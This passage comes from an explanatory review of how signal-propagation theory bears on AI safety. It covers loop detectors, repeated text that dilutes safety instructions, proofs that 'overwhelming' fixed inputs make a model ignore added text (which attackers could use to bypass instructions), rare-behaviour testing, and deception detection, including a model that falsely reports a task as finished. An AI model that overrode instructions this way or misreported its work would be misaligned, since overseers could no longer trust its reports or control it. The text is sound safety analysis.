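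False alarms also matter because loops are rare. About 3% of Apertus's responses looped, so 1,000 responses would contain about 32 loops. The probe would warn of 21 in advance and raise about 54 false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if an alarm only restarts the response. Duan and colleagues' monitor for reasoning models warned much earlier but raised far more false alarms. They tested it on equal numbers of looping and normal responses, but if only 5% of responses looped, nearly nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

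These detectors are evidence that a model's internal statistics can reveal a coming loop. But their designers found the signals and thresholds by studying trained models, not by deriving them from signal-propagation theory.

### Instructions in a repetitive context

Many safety measures depend on instructions at the start of a conversation, so it matters whether later text can cancel them. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a related case by giving models a question, then up to 1,000 copies of a claim that a particular answer is right, then a cue to answer.

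A proof that applies to trained weights shows that the final vector approaches a fixed limit as the number of copies of a phrase grows. With rotary encodings, an attention score depends on distance only through a fixed set of rotations, so over many copies the scores rise and fall in a regular, bounded way. Their average settles, and so does the attention output. Copies deep in the repeated text also become nearly identical to one another, so the argument carries over to the next layer. The argument doesn't require the tokens within a phrase to become alike.

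Repetition therefore has a limited effect on the model's choice. Suppose the original answer scores 3 points higher than the repeated one. As the copies accumulate, that lead might fall to 2, then 1.6, and settle at 1.5, and no amount of repetition would change the answer. For another question, the lead might settle at −0.5, and the model would switch to the repeated answer.

Hu and colleagues estimated this final lead for six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its sign matched the model's actual choice in 80% to 86% of cases, averaged over the models. But the estimate uses internal vectors from the same long input whose answer it predicts, so it doesn't forecast the effect of 1,000 copies from a few. Hu and colleagues also report F1, a score that ignores correct predictions of "no change". For five of the six models, the agreement rate and F1 are consistent only if the great majority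 of correct predictions were that the answer would change. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method recognises answers that repetition can't change.

Under the assumptions of Hu and colleagues' proof, a safety instruction would have no effect on the prediction in the limit of many repetitions. The attention scores have fixed bounds, so as the number of copies grows, the share of attention on any other text of fixed length shrinks to zero. In the limit, the prediction can depend only on the repeated passage and the last token. The paper describes the limit as depending on the question, but the question would have no effect either.

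That limit may be far beyond the length of texts models read in practice. Hu and colleagues tested repeated claims about answers, and some models kept their original answer after 1,000 copies, so they must still have been using the question. The study did not measure whether models stop following instructions. The theory gives a reason to test this, but it does not predict the length at which an instruction would fail.

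### Proofs about one trained model

A more direct approach is to prove something about a particular model's weights. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents a program that tries to prove that part of the input can't affect the output. A fixed text "overwhelms" a model if adding any other text, up to a given length, doesn't change the model's next token.

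The program calculates the highest and lowest attention scores that the added tokens could receive. It uses these to derive W, an upper limit on how much any output score can change. It then compares W with the gap between the two highest output scores. If W is less than half the gap, the top token can't change. For example, with a gap of 4 and W = 1.5, the top score can fall and the second can rise by at most 1.5 each, so the top token stays ahead by at least 1. If W were 2.5, the result would be inconclusive, because the true change might be much smaller than the limit.

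Stambler and colleagues tested a version of this on a single-layer transformer trained on news articles. The fixed text was up to 500 tokens long, and the added text was a quotation from *Hamlet* or a sentence by Hemingway, with its words in any order. When the fixed text was long enough, such as many copies of "what is it", the program proved that the order of the quotation's words didn't affect the next token. Ordinary testing couldn't have established this, because there are far too many orders to test one at a time.

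The limits are too loose to be useful for models with more layers, and even in the small model, the proof sometimes stopped working after a few generated tokens. But the proof is directly relevant to safety, because if the added text were a safety instruction, it would show that the model ignores that instruction. Stambler and colleagues point out that attackers could use such fixed texts to bypass instructions. The program can prove this because it reads the trained weights, which signal-propagation theory replaces with random ones.

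### Rare behaviour in repeated tests

Safety testers often sample a model many times to look for rare behaviour. Mode collapse could in principle hide such behaviour by making one answer dominate. The studies of mode collapse measured variety in stories, opinions and solutions to problems, but none tested whether a loss of variety hides dangerous outputs.

If 300 independent samples contain no dangerous output, basic statistics implies that the true rate for that prompt and those settings is probably below 1%, however little the answers vary. A lower rate can still matter. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about 1,000 times in a million, but there is only a 26% chance of seeing it in 300 samples.

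Changing the prompt poses the larger risk. Asking a model for several stories with their probabilities recovered much of the variety that post-training had removed, so an answer that almost never appears under one prompt may return under another. Trying 300 prompts may therefore reveal more than sampling one prompt 300 times. Signal-propagation theory can't estimate either risk, because it doesn't calculate the probabilities of a trained model's outputs.

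### Refusal, deception and avoiding restrictions

The theory is least useful where safety depends on what a model has learned to pursue. Suppose a developer trains two networks with identical initial weights, one on conversations in which the assistant refuses to help make a poison and the other on conversations in which it helps. The theory's inputs are the same for both networks, so its predictions are too. The copies that Dierking and colleagues trained towards opposite cultural values are a real example, and the Olmo 3 checkpoints show a similar dependence on post-training.

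Measuring the similarity of token vectors after training wouldn't show whether a model is deceptive, because a model that falsely reports having finished a task needs distinct vectors to write its report, just as an honest model does. Linear probes can pick up more specific patterns, and De Negri and colleagues cite work that used them to detect deception. But those probes are trained on examples of deceptive and honest behaviour, which aren't available for a calculation at initialisation.

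A complete theory of feature learning would include the training data and could in principle distinguish the two networks. But it would still only give output probabilities for particular prompts. To predict whether a model will work around a restriction in a new situation, researchers would also need to show in which situations the behavior has the same internal cause.

### What theorists can offer in reply

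Theorists can answer that the theory was never meant to predict behaviour. Koubbi and colleagues call avoiding rank collapse at initialisation "a prerequisite for meaningful feature learning". A model that can't learn to use its context also can't learn to follow a safety instruction. *Scaling Limits for Learning* (Bordelon, 2025) presents the theory as a guide to choosing initial weights and training methods that behave consistently as networks grow.

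Under μP, developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one, and networks of different sizes learn similar internal representations. Researchers may therefore learn more about large models from experiments on small ones, which could help safety research. But performance still improves with size, so a small model may lack the abilities that make a large one dangerous.

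The other part of the reply, probably the stronger one for safety, is that some constraints are general. For example, the limit on how much attention a single token can keep in a very long text applies to honest and deceptive models alike, so a developer can use it without knowing a model's goals. The developer could shorten the context or use a separate program to check a critical instruction. Such constraints show where a safety measure could fail, but they don't show whether a model will follow an instruction it is able to follow.

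*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) argues that a broader theory, called "learning mechanics", is already emerging. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, and interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside trained models, to biology. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares present-day AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. The theory Hoogland proposes relates the structures inside a model to its training data, the input that signal-propagation theory lacks.
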